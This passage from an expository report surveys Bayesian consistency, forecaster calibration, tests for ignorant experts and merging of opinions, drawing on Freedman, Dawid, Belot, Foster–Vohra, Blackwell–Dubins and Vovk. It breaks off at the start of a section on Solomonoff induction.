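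The prior that led to certainty in Q violates this condition because every Pₘ has infinite divergence from P. We can repair the prior by replacing each Pₘ with a mixture that gives weight 1/m to Q and the rest to Pₘ. For m above 1, the mixture still resembles P but no longer excludes any outcome, and its divergence from P tends to zero as m grows. The steeply declining weights then no longer lead to certainty in Q. For example, the mixture with m = 12 has a prior weight below 10⁻¹²⁰⁰, but on average its posterior probability overtakes that of Q after about 1,700 rolls.

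Schwartz's condition is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. The prior with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on violates it and is still consistent at P. In another example, from Kleijn, the observations come from an interval of known length but unknown position. No prior can meet the condition there, because shifting the interval even slightly makes the divergence infinite, but the posterior can still be consistent. Kleijn concludes that Freedman's theorem shows only that Doob's theorem needs an extra condition to cover every hypothesis.

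The problem can arise even in a model with a single parameter, as an example by Schwartz shows. If θ = 0, observations are uniform between 0 and 1. For small positive θ, they have a density of only about e^(−1/θ) between 0 and θ. When the true value is 0, an observation lands in that interval with probability θ and then multiplies the likelihood of θ by about e^(−1/θ). On average, each observation therefore lowers the likelihood of θ by a factor of about e, however close θ is to 0, and by a smaller factor for somewhat larger θ. A uniform prior is still consistent at 0, because it gives enough weight to values of θ so small that no observation has yet landed in their intervals, but a prior whose density falls fast enough near 0 is inconsistent there.

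### A prior that Bayesians had proposed

Many Bayesians objected that nobody would ever use the priors in Freedman's examples. Diaconis and Freedman therefore studied a method that a practicing statistician, Siddhartha Dalal, had proposed. It applies to repeated measurements of a quantity, where the errors have an unknown distribution that is symmetric around zero. The prior for the errors is a symmetrized version of the *Dirichlet* prior, which is tail-free and consistent for the infinite die. Diaconis and Freedman centered this prior on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails.

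For some error distributions with three peaks, the highest at zero, the resulting estimate never converges. In large samples it lies near a point above the true value about half the time, and near a point equally far below it the rest of the time. The ordinary sample mean would converge to the true value.

This happens because the posterior behaves almost as if the errors were Cauchy. It concentrates on the values t that minimize the average of log(1 + (X − t)²) over the measurements X. Suppose the true value is 0, and half of the measurements are 2 and half are −2. The average is log 5 at the true value but only log 4 at √3 and −√3. Each measurement therefore multiplies the odds of either wrong value against the true one by 5/4 on average, or by about 5 billion after 100 measurements. A slight excess of 2s or −2s determines which wrong value the posterior concentrates on. Diaconis and Freedman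 smooth this two-point distribution into their three-peaked one.

In a comment printed with Diaconis and Freedman's paper, Andrew Barron argued that the Dirichlet is a poor prior because it makes the likelihood of the data exponentially smaller than any fixed error density does.

Diaconis and Freedman still thought that someone who really has a sharply defined prior should use it, and that failure on a set of prior probability zero is then irrelevant. But most people have only rough opinions and choose the details of their priors for mathematical convenience. In problems with many parameters, they warned, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have." They recommended generating imaginary data from various hypotheses, computing the posterior, and revising the prior if the result seems unreasonable. Skyrms's reply to Belot doesn't apply to someone doing this, because they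 haven't yet settled on a prior.

Later work mostly looked for priors that provably succeed. According to *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025), statisticians extended Schwartz's theorem to stricter notions of closeness, usually by also limiting the prior weight of very complex hypotheses. Amewou-Atisso, Ghosal and colleagues returned to unknown symmetric errors, this time in linear regression, and proved consistency for priors that give positive weight to suitable neighborhoods of the true error distribution. Consistency can still depend on the details of the prior. Diaconis and Freedman (1998), in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, studied an unknown function of infinitely many yes/no variables, with a prior that mixes functions of the first k variables for different k. The estimates are consistent for every function if the prior for each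 k is a standard normal distribution, but generally inconsistent if it is flat.

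## Forecasters certain of their own calibration

A weather forecaster who announces a chance of snow every morning may have no fixed list of chances to learn, but we can still compare the forecasts with the weather that followed. The forecaster is *calibrated* if, in the long run, it snows on about 30 percent of the days when the forecast was about 30 percent, and the same holds for every other forecast value.

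Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that every Bayesian forecaster gives probability one to being calibrated, even on days selected as the forecasts arrive. For example, an inspector might decide each morning whether to include the coming day in a sample, using the past weather and that morning's forecast probability of snow. The error on a day is 1 minus the forecast if it snows and minus the forecast if it doesn't. If the sample grows forever, its average error tends to zero with probability one under the forecaster's prior.

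To prove this, we multiply the error on the k-th day of the sample by 1/k and keep a running total. Under the prior, each error has an expected value of zero whatever came before, and a variance of at most 1/4. The variance of the total therefore never exceeds (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/4, or about 0.41. A running total of this kind with bounded variance converges with probability one, and whenever it converges, the plain average of the errors tends to zero.

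Dawid thought this was a problem for Bayesianism. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature every day and gives a probability of one half to the next day's high exceeding it. Even if 80 percent of the highs over many years have exceeded the named temperatures, the forecaster must still give a probability of one half for the next day. Adjusting the forecasts to fit the record would mean abandoning the prior. Since real forecasters are often miscalibrated, Dawid held that a reasonable person should give some probability to being miscalibrated. He recommended treating one's own prior like a statistical system built by someone else, using it while it works and replacing it when it doesn't. He admitted that this is incoherent.

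Joseph Kadane replied, in a comment printed with the paper, that no finite record contradicts a claim about the infinite long run. A complete prior also specifies in advance how the forecaster would respond to every possible record, so a bad record gives no new reason to change the prior. That is a good defense of an ideal agent. But Kadane also thought that no human could write down such a prior, and Dawid's advice is sensible for people who work with rough substitutes.

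### Snow whenever the forecast is low

Dawid had left open whether some prior might be calibrated on every sequence. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, ruled this out with an environment where the chance of snow depends on the forecast x. The chance is x + 1/2 when x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x otherwise, so it snows on 80 percent of days when the forecast is 30 percent, and on 30 percent of days when it is 70 percent. Dawid gave a simpler example, in which it snows exactly when the forecast is below one half.

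*Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot 2013) turned Dawid's example into a topological theorem about a very weak kind of calibration. This kind only requires the average error to tend to zero both on days when the forecast is at least one half ("high days") and on days when it is below one half ("low days").

Suppose a forecaster models snowfall as flips of a coin with a uniform prior over its bias. After k snowy days out of n, the forecast probability of snow is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If it snows on each of the first 100 days, the forecast rises to 101/102, and the average error is about 0.04. An opponent then takes control of the weather and keeps it dry as long as the forecast is at least one half. After 54 dry days the forecast is still 0.65, so all 154 days have been high days, and their average error has fallen below −0.25.

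Against any forecaster, 3n days of this treatment are enough after a record of n days:

1. On low days, past errors are above −1/2. The opponent makes it snow, so new errors are above 1/2.
2. On high days, past errors are at most 1/2. The opponent keeps it dry, so new errors are at most −1/2.
3. Of the 3n new days, either the low days number at least three times the past low days, or the high days number at least three times the past high days.
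4. In a group with three times as many new days as old ones, the average error is at least (3 × 1/2 − 1/2)/4 = 1/4 in size.

In the Banach–Mazur game, Player II can append such a block on every turn. The average error on the high days or on the low days then exceeds 1/4 in absolute value infinitely often, so the streams on which the forecaster is calibrated are meager. Since there are only countably many computable forecasters, none of them is calibrated on a typical stream.

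A Bayesian forecaster isn't worried by this opponent, who always chooses an outcome that the forecaster considered no more likely than the alternative. After 100 days, the forecaster therefore gives a probability of at most 2⁻³⁰⁰ to the next 300 days all following the opponent's rule. After n days, the bound for the next 3n days is 8⁻ⁿ. These bounds have a finite sum, so the forecaster is certain that only finitely many of these blocks will follow the rule.

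### Whether the failures matter in practice

Mark Schervish, also commenting on Oakes in 1985, proved that every forecaster fails on uncountably many streams, and that uncountably many streams defeat every computable forecaster. He concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability." Dawid answered that the streams that defeat every computable forecaster must still be sparse in some sense, because every computable Bayesian gives them probability zero. Belot's theorem is a reply to Dawid, since these streams are residual. It won't persuade anyone who thinks topology has no bearing on belief. But it does show that every prior fails on typical streams, whereas for the infinite die a careful choice of prior gives success at every hypothesis.

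Belot grants that a pragmatic statistician has no special problem, and cites Schervish's view that calibration is remote from practical questions. The problem matters more for Dawid's account of objective probability. In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985), Dawid proved that any two sequences of forecasts for the same stream of outcomes must eventually agree if both are calibrated in a strong sense. He proposed to treat the agreed values as the objective probabilities for that stream. On a typical stream, no computable forecaster is calibrated even in Belot's weak sense, so the proposal yields no computable objective probabilities there.

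However, the theorem depends on the sharp cutoff at one half. Suppose the opponent in the example continues past the 54th dry day. From the 101st dry day onward, the forecast alternates between exactly 0.5 and a value just below it, such as 0.498. It snows whenever the forecast is just below 0.5 and never when it is 0.5. Anyone who rounds both values to 50 percent will find that it snows on half of those days, which matches the rounded forecast.

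A smoother definition of calibration replaces the cutoff with weights that vary continuously with the forecast, so that 0.498 and 0.5 count almost equally, and requires the average weighted error over all days to tend to zero. Some deterministic rules achieve this on every stream. If we keep such a rule's forecasts slightly away from 0 and 1, it gives every finite string a positive probability, so it is a Bayesian prior with full support. Some Bayesians are therefore calibrated on every stream in this smoother sense, which seems to be all that a user of forecasts could want from calibration.

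### Hiding the forecast behind a coin flip

A forecaster can also defeat the opponent by randomizing. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who flips coins can make forecasts and frequencies agree as closely as desired on any sequence. The opponent may know the method and all past forecasts, but must choose each day's weather without seeing that day's flip. Belot points out that randomizing makes no difference if the opponent sees the forecast first.

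For example, a forecaster might flip a fair coin each day to choose between 0.49 and 0.51 as the probability of snow. An opponent who can't see the flip can't make it snow only on days with the lower forecast. But the opponent could make it snow every day, so the forecaster must also adapt to the record.

The general proof, as presented in *Calibration* by Foster and Vohra (2011), uses the minimax theorem for games in which one player's loss is the other's gain. The forecaster's loss is the average squared gap between each forecast value and the frequency of snow on the days with that forecast, weighted by the share of such days. If the forecaster knew the opponent's plan, including the chances of any random choices in it, they could announce each day's true chance of snow, rounded to a multiple of 1/k, and their expected loss over a long enough period would be at most about 1/k. The minimax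 theorem then implies that a single randomized strategy achieves the same bound against every plan. According to *Faster online calibration without randomization* by Gupta and Ramdas (2022), the best error rate that randomized forecasters can guarantee in general shrinks like 1/√T over T days.

Like the regret bounds of online learning, this guarantee covers every sequence and needs no prior over sequences. It is consistent with Belot's theorem because the forecaster becomes deterministic once all of its coin flips are fixed, and it then fails on a residual set of streams. For any fixed stream, the forecaster still succeeds with probability one over the flips. The "almost surely" in the guarantee therefore refers to coins the forecaster can actually toss, not to beliefs about the weather.

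This success is weak evidence of expertise, though, because the method uses no meteorology. Foster and Hart (2023) give an example in which it rains every second day. One forecaster alternates between 100 percent and 0 percent, and another always says 50 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella. Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra that a randomizing forecaster can pass any countable collection of such checks, even one that includes all the computable checks, on every sequence.

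### Meager sets as a test of expertise

Suppose an expert hands over a complete probability measure for the stream before any data arrive, and a tester must decide whether the measure is right. Sandroni proved in 2003 that if a test always reaches a verdict by a fixed date and passes the true measure with probability at least 1 − ε, an ignorant expert can pass with at least that probability on every sequence by choosing predictions at random. Finding the right random strategy may still be hard. Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a fast test that an ignorant expert can pass only by factoring large numbers.

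*Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2006) drops the fixed date and uses topology instead. Every measure p gives probability one to some meager set of streams, and the test passes p exactly when the observed stream falls in that set. A true p therefore passes with probability one, while a false p fails with probability one under every true measure outside a meager set of measures, because topologically typical measures give any fixed meager set of streams probability zero. For the prediction that a fair coin generates the bits, the test could check whether the frequency of 1s tends to one half.

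No test can rule out every false prediction, because any stream on which the fair-coin prediction passes might come from a source that was bound to produce that stream. But a tester can reject a prediction in finite time by accepting a small risk of rejecting a true one. For example, the test could reject the fair-coin prediction if the frequency is ever more than 0.1 away from one half after day 1,000, or more than 0.01 away after day 100,000, and so on, with each date late enough to keep the total risk small.

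The guarantee against false predictions is weaker than it sounds. In a typical environment, the frequency swings between 0 and 1 forever, and few testers worry about that alternative. The frequency test also accepts the fair-coin prediction on the stream 010101…. Dekel and Feinberg acknowledge that their tests don't distinguish coarse predictions from finer ones, and find it surprising, "perhaps too strong", that a single realization could reveal so much about a distribution.

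An ignorant expert can still pass some of these tests by randomizing. To prevent this, Dekel and Feinberg assume the continuum hypothesis, which implies the existence of a *Lusin set*, an uncountable set of streams that shares at most countably many members with any meager set. They modify the test so that on a stream in the Lusin set, a prediction passes only if it gave that individual stream positive probability. For each prediction, this removes only countably many streams from the passing set, each with probability zero, so a true prediction still passes with probability one. But averaging an expert's randomly chosen predictions gives a single measure, which can assign positive probability to only countably many individual streams. The ignorant expert fails with probability one on every other stream in the Lusin set.

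Those streams form a nonmeager set, but they have probability zero in any environment where each individual stream has probability zero. The tester therefore can't be sure of catching the expert in any such environment, including a fair coin. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed another test that ignorant experts can't pass by randomizing. According to Dekel and Feinberg, Olszewski and Sandroni's argument doesn't use the continuum hypothesis and makes the ignorant expert fail on a residual set of streams.

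### Experts whose opinions need not merge

In *Merging and Testing Opinions*, Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) allow experts to hold finitely additive opinions. They find that whether one can unmask an ignorant expert depends on whether evidence can produce agreement. An opinion Q is compatible with P if, for every sequence of events whose probability under P tends to zero, the probability under Q also tends to zero. P has the *merging property* if, for every compatible Q, the forecasts of P and Q about all future events become close, with a probability under Q that tends to one. By a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, all countably additive opinions have this property.

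Some finitely additive opinions lack this property. The agent described earlier, which gives half its prior weight to a fair coin, always assigns probability one half to the stream ending in zeros. A second agent, sure that the coin is fair, always assigns this probability zero. The second agent's opinion is compatible with the first's, but no data will bring the two opinions together.

Pomatto and colleagues prove that if experts may announce any opinion, an ignorant expert can pass any test that rejects honest experts with probability at most ε and makes its rejections in finite time. On every stream, the expert's chance of passing can be arbitrarily close to 1 − ε. If experts may announce only opinions with the merging property, a simple test works. The tester picks one stream, say all zeros, and rejects an expert once the data have matched an initial stretch of it to which the expert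 gave probability below ε. With ε = 1/1,000, an expert who predicted a fair coin fails after 10 zeros, and one who predicted a coin that lands 0 with probability 0.99 fails after 688. An ignorant expert who chooses at random among finitely many opinions is sure to fail if the run of zeros is long enough.

Without the merging property, an expert could be certain that the stream will begin with a run of zeros longer than any given length, followed by tosses of a fair coin. The expert would then assign probability one to every finite run of zeros at the start of the stream, so no such run could be evidence against this opinion.

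The test with the merging property has limited reliability against ignorant experts, because it may never catch them if a 1 appears early. Pomatto and colleagues show that no test for the whole class of merging opinions can fail ignorant experts on all but a meager set of streams without also failing some honest experts. Some of these opinions, though only finitely additive, give every meager set probability zero. If a test passes such an opinion only on a meager set, an honest expert who holds it fails with probability one. Otherwise, an ignorant expert can announce the same opinion and pass on a nonmeager set.

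## Two agents whose forecasts converge

The tests for expertise depended on whether evidence would bring two forecasters into agreement. The basic result about this is Blackwell and Dubins's 1962 theorem, which applies to two people with different priors and also to one forecaster facing an environment.

Let the measure λ be the environment and the measure μ the forecaster's prior. The environment λ is *absolutely continuous* with respect to μ if every event with positive probability under λ also has positive probability under μ. The *total variation distance* between two measures is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Blackwell and Dubins proved that if λ is absolutely continuous with respect to μ, then μ *merges* with λ, meaning that with λ-probability one the total variation distance between their forecasts about the whole future tends to zero as the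 data accumulate.

A forecaster can satisfy the condition by giving the environment positive prior weight. If the prior weight of λ is 1 percent, an event with λ-probability p has prior probability at least p/100. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of someone who observes ravens and asks whether all of them are black. No finite sample can verify this, but the observer's probability that all ravens are black still approaches its probability under the environment.

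### Why the condition is needed

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* proves the theorem with a likelihood ratio. Let Zₙ be the λ-probability of the first n bits divided by their μ-probability. If the bits come from μ, the expected next value of Zₙ always equals its current value. By absolute continuity, Zₙ is the forecaster's current estimate of a limit, Z. After n bits, the total variation distance between the two forecasts equals the forecaster's expectation of |Z − Zₙ|, divided by 2Zₙ. This distance tends to zero with λ-probability one, because the expectation tends to zero as the data determine Z, and Zₙ tends to Z, which λ gives probability zero of being zero.

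For example, suppose a forecaster splits its prior equally between a fair coin and a coin λ that lands 1 with probability 0.9. Then Zₙ is twice the posterior weight of λ. If λ generates the data, Zₙ tends to 2 and the forecasts converge. If the fair coin generates the data, Zₙ tends to 0, and the forecaster's probability for a 1 tends to 0.5 while λ's stays at 0.9. The guarantee therefore holds with probability one under λ, but not under the forecaster's prior.

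Conversely, merging requires absolute continuity. Suppose μ has full support, and an event A has positive probability under λ but zero under μ. No data can raise the forecaster's probability for A above zero. But by Lévy's theorem, the probability of A under λ, given the data, tends to 1 if A is true, so with positive probability the distance tends to 1. Belot credits this converse to Ehud Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky (1996), whereas Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, credits it to Ehud Kalai and Lehrer (1994). Pomatto and colleagues prove a version for finitely additive opinions.

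### Agreeing about the next toss

A uniform prior over a coin's bias doesn't merge with any particular coin. If the coin lands 1 with probability 0.65, the frequency of 1s tends to 0.65 with probability one. The prior gives this event probability zero because it spreads its weight over a continuum of biases, and the probability stays zero whatever data it is updated on. But its forecast for the next toss still approaches 0.65.

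Kalai and Lehrer therefore studied *weak merging*, which requires only that the forecasts for the next bit, or for any fixed number of bits ahead, converge with λ-probability one. Lehrer and Smorodinsky relaxed this further to *almost weak merging*, which permits large errors as long as the share of times with such errors tends to zero. Belot gives an example in which the bits at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are the successive binary digits of π, and a fair coin generates the rest. A forecaster who always gives a probability of one half is off by one half at each of those positions, but only six of them fall among the first million bits.

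Almost weak merging is enough for a sufficiently patient agent to make nearly optimal decisions, according to *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014). Lehrer and Smorodinsky characterized almost weak merging in terms of relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. As of 2014, nobody had found a similar characterization of weak merging.

A theorem by Yuri Kabanov, Robert Liptser and Albert Shiryaev explains how the uniform prior can learn the next-toss chance without merging. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, state it for measures with full support. If two forecasters give the next bit probabilities p and q of being 1, the squared *Hellinger distance* between these forecasts is

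(√p − √q)² + (√(1 − p) − √(1 − q))².

The squared distance between two forecasts p and q is roughly proportional to (p − q)² when p and q are close to each other and not close to 0 or 1. The environment λ is absolutely continuous with respect to μ exactly when, with λ-probability one, these squared distances have a finite sum over all times. The uniform prior's error after n tosses is typically of order 1/√n, so its squared error is of order 1/n. The errors tend to zero, but the sum of their squares grows like log n.

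Two agents who are both unsure of the bias can still merge with each other. In an example from QuantEcon, a skeptic initially gives probability 1/9 to a toss landing 1, and an optimist gives it 8/9. After k ones in n tosses, their forecasts are (k + 1)/(n + 9) and (k + 8)/(n + 9). These differ by 7/(n + 9), and the squares of the differences have a finite sum. In a simulation with a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.65, the total variation distance between the agents' probability distributions over all future tosses fell from 0.99 to 0.23 after 600 tosses. By then, their forecasts for the next toss differed by about 0.01. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't apply to that coin, because both agents give its limiting frequency probability zero, but a separate theorem about posterior distributions shows that they still converge.

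Mixing a forecaster with other measures also affects the three standards differently. If μ merges with λ, then so does any mixture that gives μ positive weight, because absolute continuity carries over to the mixture. A forecaster can therefore always add countably many environments to those it merges with, so no forecaster is best. But mixing can destroy weak merging. Suppose a coin always lands 1, which the uniform prior learns to predict. Mix this prior equally with a second measure that gives a 1 probability one at every position except 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where it gives a 1 probability one half. After 999,999 ones, the uniform prior has given the data probability one in a million, and the second measure has given them 1/32. The mixture's forecasts are therefore almost the same as the second measure's, so at position 1,000,000 it gives a 1 a probability of about one half. The same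 happens at every later power of ten. Belot reports that Daniil Ryabko and Marcus Hutter found an example of this kind, and that Lehrer and Smorodinsky proved that any such mixture still achieves almost weak merging.

### Typical environments defeat every forecaster

Each forecaster merges with an uncountable set of environments, and this set is dense, so it has members arbitrarily close to any given environment. We can construct a member by choosing the probabilities of all strings of some length freely and then letting the later bits follow the forecaster's own conditional probabilities. But Yuichi Noguchi showed in 2015 that the set is also meager. Belot gives a short proof. The forecaster's prior μ gives probability one to some meager set of streams, and by absolute continuity, so does every environment with which μ merges. But a typical environment gives those streams probability zero,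 so μ merges with only a meager set of environments.

This proof doesn't cover weak merging, because a forecaster can learn next-bit chances in environments that disagree with it completely about infinite sequences. Belot reads Noguchi as conjecturing that the set of environments a forecaster learns in this weaker sense need not be meager. Belot proves that the set is always meager, for both weak merging and almost weak merging.

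His proof constructs environments in which the forecaster does badly. It starts with any environment that gives every string positive probability and keeps its probabilities for the first 1,000 bits. From then on, it gives probability 0.9 to whichever value of the next bit the forecaster considers less likely. The forecaster gives that value probability at most 0.5, so its forecast is off by at least 0.4. After more than 1,000 of these further bits, the forecaster has been wrong by that much more than half of the time. In every environment close enough to this one, it is off by at least 0.2 at the same times, so it has been off by at least 0.2 more than half of the time. We can repeat this construction any number of times, starting near any environment. For every n, the environments in which the forecaster reaches such a record fewer than n times therefore form a nowhere dense set. Every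 environment where the forecaster achieves almost weak merging belongs to one of these sets, so those environments form a meager set.

In a typical environment, the forecaster's record becomes this bad infinitely often on every stream. Since there are only countably many computable forecasters, all of them fail this way in a typical environment.

Belot also uses the tilt to define an *evil twin* for any forecaster μ. The twin always gives probability 0.9 to the bit to which μ gives the lower probability. For example, if μ uses the uniform prior, then after nine 1s in ten bits it gives another 1 a probability of 0.83, and its twin gives it 0.1. The two forecasts always differ by at least 0.4, so whatever the true chance is, at least one of them is off by at least 0.2. The two forecasters therefore can't both be accurate at nearly all times, so they can't both learn the same environment, even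 in the weakest of the three senses.

The twin learns at least the environment whose chances match its own forecasts. The twin of the uniform prior treats a 1 as likely whenever 0s have been more common, and vice versa. We can imagine a machine that generates data this way, but few people would bet on it in general. Topological size provides no reason to prefer the uniform prior to its twin, because each learns a dense, uncountable and meager set of environments. Belot concludes that choosing a method means making "a bet about what the world is like". He accepts that the problem becomes easy with enough background knowledge, such as knowing that a coin generates the data. His theorem is therefore strong evidence that learning needs assumptions, but it doesn't help anyone choose them.

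### Another notion of closeness

These results depend on what it means for two environments to be close. The usual topology compares the probabilities they assign to finite strings. Belot regards this choice as natural but not the only reasonable one, and leaves open whether failure would be typical under others.

Total variation distance is a much stricter alternative. By this measure a fair coin is as far as possible from a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.501, because their frequencies of 1s have different limits. The following argument, which is original to this report, shows that failure remains typical for all three standards. A forecaster *learns* an environment if it meets the chosen standard there with probability one.

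1. Suppose that λ is within δ of an environment λ′ that the forecaster learns. There is a set E with λ′-probability zero, and hence λ-probability at most δ, such that λ conditioned on avoiding E is absolutely continuous with respect to λ′. This conditioned measure is also absolutely continuous with respect to λ. By Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, both λ and λ′ merge with it, so outside E their forecasts approach each other with λ-probability one. The forecaster tracks λ′ on those streams, so it tracks λ as well. Its probability of success under λ is therefore at least 1 − δ.
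2. If environments that the forecaster learns come arbitrarily close to λ, then step 1 applies for every δ > 0, so the forecaster learns λ too. The environments it learns form a closed set.
3. Mix an environment that the forecaster learns with a small share ε of the forecaster's evil twin. If the bits come from the twin's share, the mixture merges with the twin, whose forecasts always differ from the forecaster's by at least 0.4. The forecaster therefore fails in the mixture with probability at least ε. The mixture is within ε of the original environment, so the closed set contains no region around any of its members.

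A closed set of this kind is nowhere dense. Under total variation distance, the environments that a forecaster learns are therefore not even dense.

Belot's main conclusion still holds in total variation, but failure is no longer certain in a typical environment, as it is in his topology. A typical environment instead gives the forecaster some chance of success and some chance of failure. By the same reasoning as in step 1, the forecaster's probability of success differs by at most δ between two environments within δ of each other. If we mix any environment with a share ε of the forecaster's own prior, the forecaster succeeds in the mixture with probability at least ε. The environments where it has some chance of success are therefore open and dense, and so are those where it has some chance of failure.

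### Priors drawn at random

If environments typically defeat a forecaster, we might expect two arbitrary forecasters to disagree. In 1997 Ronald Miller and Chris Sanchirico argued that almost everybody disagrees almost all the time. Under a very permissive definition of drawing two priors at random, the two agents will, with probability one, have no chance of coming to agree even about the next bit, and each will be certain of something the other considers impossible.

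Drawing the priors at random shows why. For each finite string, we draw each agent's probability that the next symbol is 1 independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. After any given string, the two forecasts differ by more than 1/4 with probability 9/16. Nothing earlier affects the next pair of draws, so with probability one the forecasts differ by this much infinitely often.

Belot proves a topological counterpart for merging. For any forecaster μ, a typical forecaster merges with none of the environments with which μ merges. Here, shared opinions are rare both in the sense of category and under a probability measure over priors. But both results concern priors with no common structure. The skeptic and the optimist about the coin both assume that the order of the tosses doesn't matter, and this assumption is most of what they need to merge. Agreement among scientists therefore isn't evidence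 that the data alone produced it.

### Players who predict each other

Absolute continuity is harder to justify when the environment contains another learner. Kalai and Lehrer applied merging to repeated games in which each player chooses the best response to their beliefs about the others. According to Huttegger and colleagues, the result is that rational players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is optimal given the others, if actual play is absolutely continuous with respect to their beliefs. This condition holds if each player gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use.

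Matching pennies shows how this can fail. Each round, two players choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player thinks the other is tossing a coin of unknown bias, with a uniform prior over the bias. Each player's best response is then to choose one side outright based on the current forecast, so neither randomizes. By a theorem Julia Robinson proved in 1951, the frequency of heads tends to one half for both players. Each player's forecast therefore approaches one half even though the other's next move is always fully determined, so the forecasts don't achieve even almost weak merging.

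Richer beliefs don't remove the problem. John Nachbar showed in 1997, and more generally in 2005, that in many repeated games, if players anticipate a varied enough range of strategies and can learn to predict any of them, they don't anticipate each other's best responses.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found in 2001 that the difficulty can persist whatever learning rules the players use. They made small random changes to the payoffs of games like matching pennies, so that neither player knows the other's payoffs. Roughly, a rational player is then almost never indifferent between two moves, so they make a definite choice. If both players could predict these choices, one of them would want to choose differently. With probability one over the random payoffs, at least one player fails to learn to predict the other.

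These failures are more worrying than those in Belot's theorem because they arise from the other player's ordinary self-interest, without anyone having to design an environment against the forecaster. In Foster and Young's games, failure is also typical by the standard of probability. The impossibility isn't universal, since agents that can consult a suitable oracle can model one another consistently.

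### Streams on which opinions merge

Even when absolute continuity holds, merging can fail on topologically typical streams. Let ν be any forecaster, and let a second agent give half of its prior to ν and half to ν's evil twin. By Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, ν gives probability one to the second agent's forecasts approaching its own. Each time ν's less likely bit occurs, the second agent's odds on the twin rise by a factor of at least 1.8. After any data, a long enough run of such bits makes the second agent almost sure of the twin, and the two forecasts then differ by almost 0.4 or more. In the Banach–Mazur game, Player II can append such a run on every turn. The forecasts therefore differ by this much infinitely often on a residual set of streams, to which ν gives probability zero.

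In *Convergence of opinions*, Vovk (2023) proves a version of the theorem that covers every stream. He was dissatisfied with the original because it requires two forecasters to agree about which events have probability zero. If they disagree only about two events, and for each event one forecaster gives a probability of one in a million and the other gives zero, the original theorem doesn't apply. In Vovk's version, a sceptic bets against each forecaster at that forecaster's own odds, starting with one unit of money against each. The sceptic has a strategy that guarantees either that the forecasts about the whole future converge or that the winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit.

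Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second forecasters gave to the bit that occurred. The sceptic's money is multiplied by √(q/p)/H in the bet against the first forecaster and by √(p/q)/H in the bet against the second, where H is the sum of √(pq) over the two possible values of the bit. The product of these factors is 1/H². H is below 1 whenever the forecasts differ, so the product is then above 1. If one forecaster always assigns probability 1/2 to a 1 and the other always assigns it 1/3, H is about 0.986. After 1,000 bits, whatever they were, the sceptic's money against at least one of the forecasters has grown by a factor of at least about two million.

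So even on the streams where merging fails, a bettor can always profit from persistent disagreement. Vovk notes that his theorem, like the original, is only asymptotic and gives no rate at which the forecasts converge or the winnings grow. More precise results exist only for forecasts one step ahead.

Algorithmic randomness describes more exactly the streams on which merging succeeds. A stream is Martin-Löf random if it passes every Martin-Löf test, or equivalently, if no betting strategy whose winnings a program can approximate from below makes unlimited money on it at the prior's odds. *Schnorr randomness* uses only the Martin-Löf tests in which a program can also compute the probability of each set to any precision, so more streams qualify as random.

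Zaffora Blando uses these notions to say when two computable priors are compatible. If every stream that is Martin-Löf random relative to μ is also Martin-Löf random relative to ν, then μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ν, and so ν merges with μ. Suppose instead that some event had ν-probability zero but μ-probability above 1/10. For every n, a program could then find finitely many cylinders with total ν-probability below 2⁻ⁿ and total μ-probability above 1/10. We could use these cylinders to build a test for ν, and the set of streams that fail it would have μ-probability at least 1/10. Some of those streams would be random relative to μ but not relative to ν, which contradicts the assumption.

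Agreement about which streams are Schnorr random also leads to merging, but agreement about Kurtz randomness does not. Kurtz random streams need not obey the law of large numbers, so two agents can agree about which streams are Kurtz random and still expect different long-run patterns. Zaffora Blando leaves open whether this agreement is enough for weak merging. Agreement about Martin-Löf or Schnorr randomness is sufficient for merging but not necessary, since some priors merge without either kind of agreement.

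Huttegger and colleagues go further and characterize random streams by merging. Fix a computable prior ν with full support, and let s be the first n bits of a stream. They call another computable prior μ with full support initially close to ν if the expected value of log(ν(s)/μ(s)) under ν stays bounded as n grows. Every μ that gives ν positive weight w is initially close to ν, because the expected value is at most log(1/w). A stream is Martin-Löf random relative to ν exactly when, for every μ initially close to ν, the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the two agents' successive next-bit forecasts along the stream have a finite sum. The same condition characterizes the Schnorr random streams if we consider only those μ for which the least upper bound of the expected values is computable.

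A finite sum implies that the next-bit forecasts converge and that large gaps are rare. So ν weakly merges with every initially close agent on any stream that obeys every effective statistical law implied by ν. This condition describes the streams where agreement is guaranteed much more precisely than "with probability one" does. But these streams, the Martin-Löf random ones, form a meager set, so on a typical stream the sum is infinite for at least one initially close agent. One such agent gives half of its prior to ν's evil twin, and on typical streams its forecasts don't even converge to those of ν.

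## Solomonoff induction

A forecaster merges with every environment that has positive weight in its prior, so it seems natural to give weight to as many environments as possible. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives weight to every environment a computer could simulate. There is an explicit bound on the total error of the resulting forecasts in any such environment, but no program can compute those forecasts.

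### A mixture over programs

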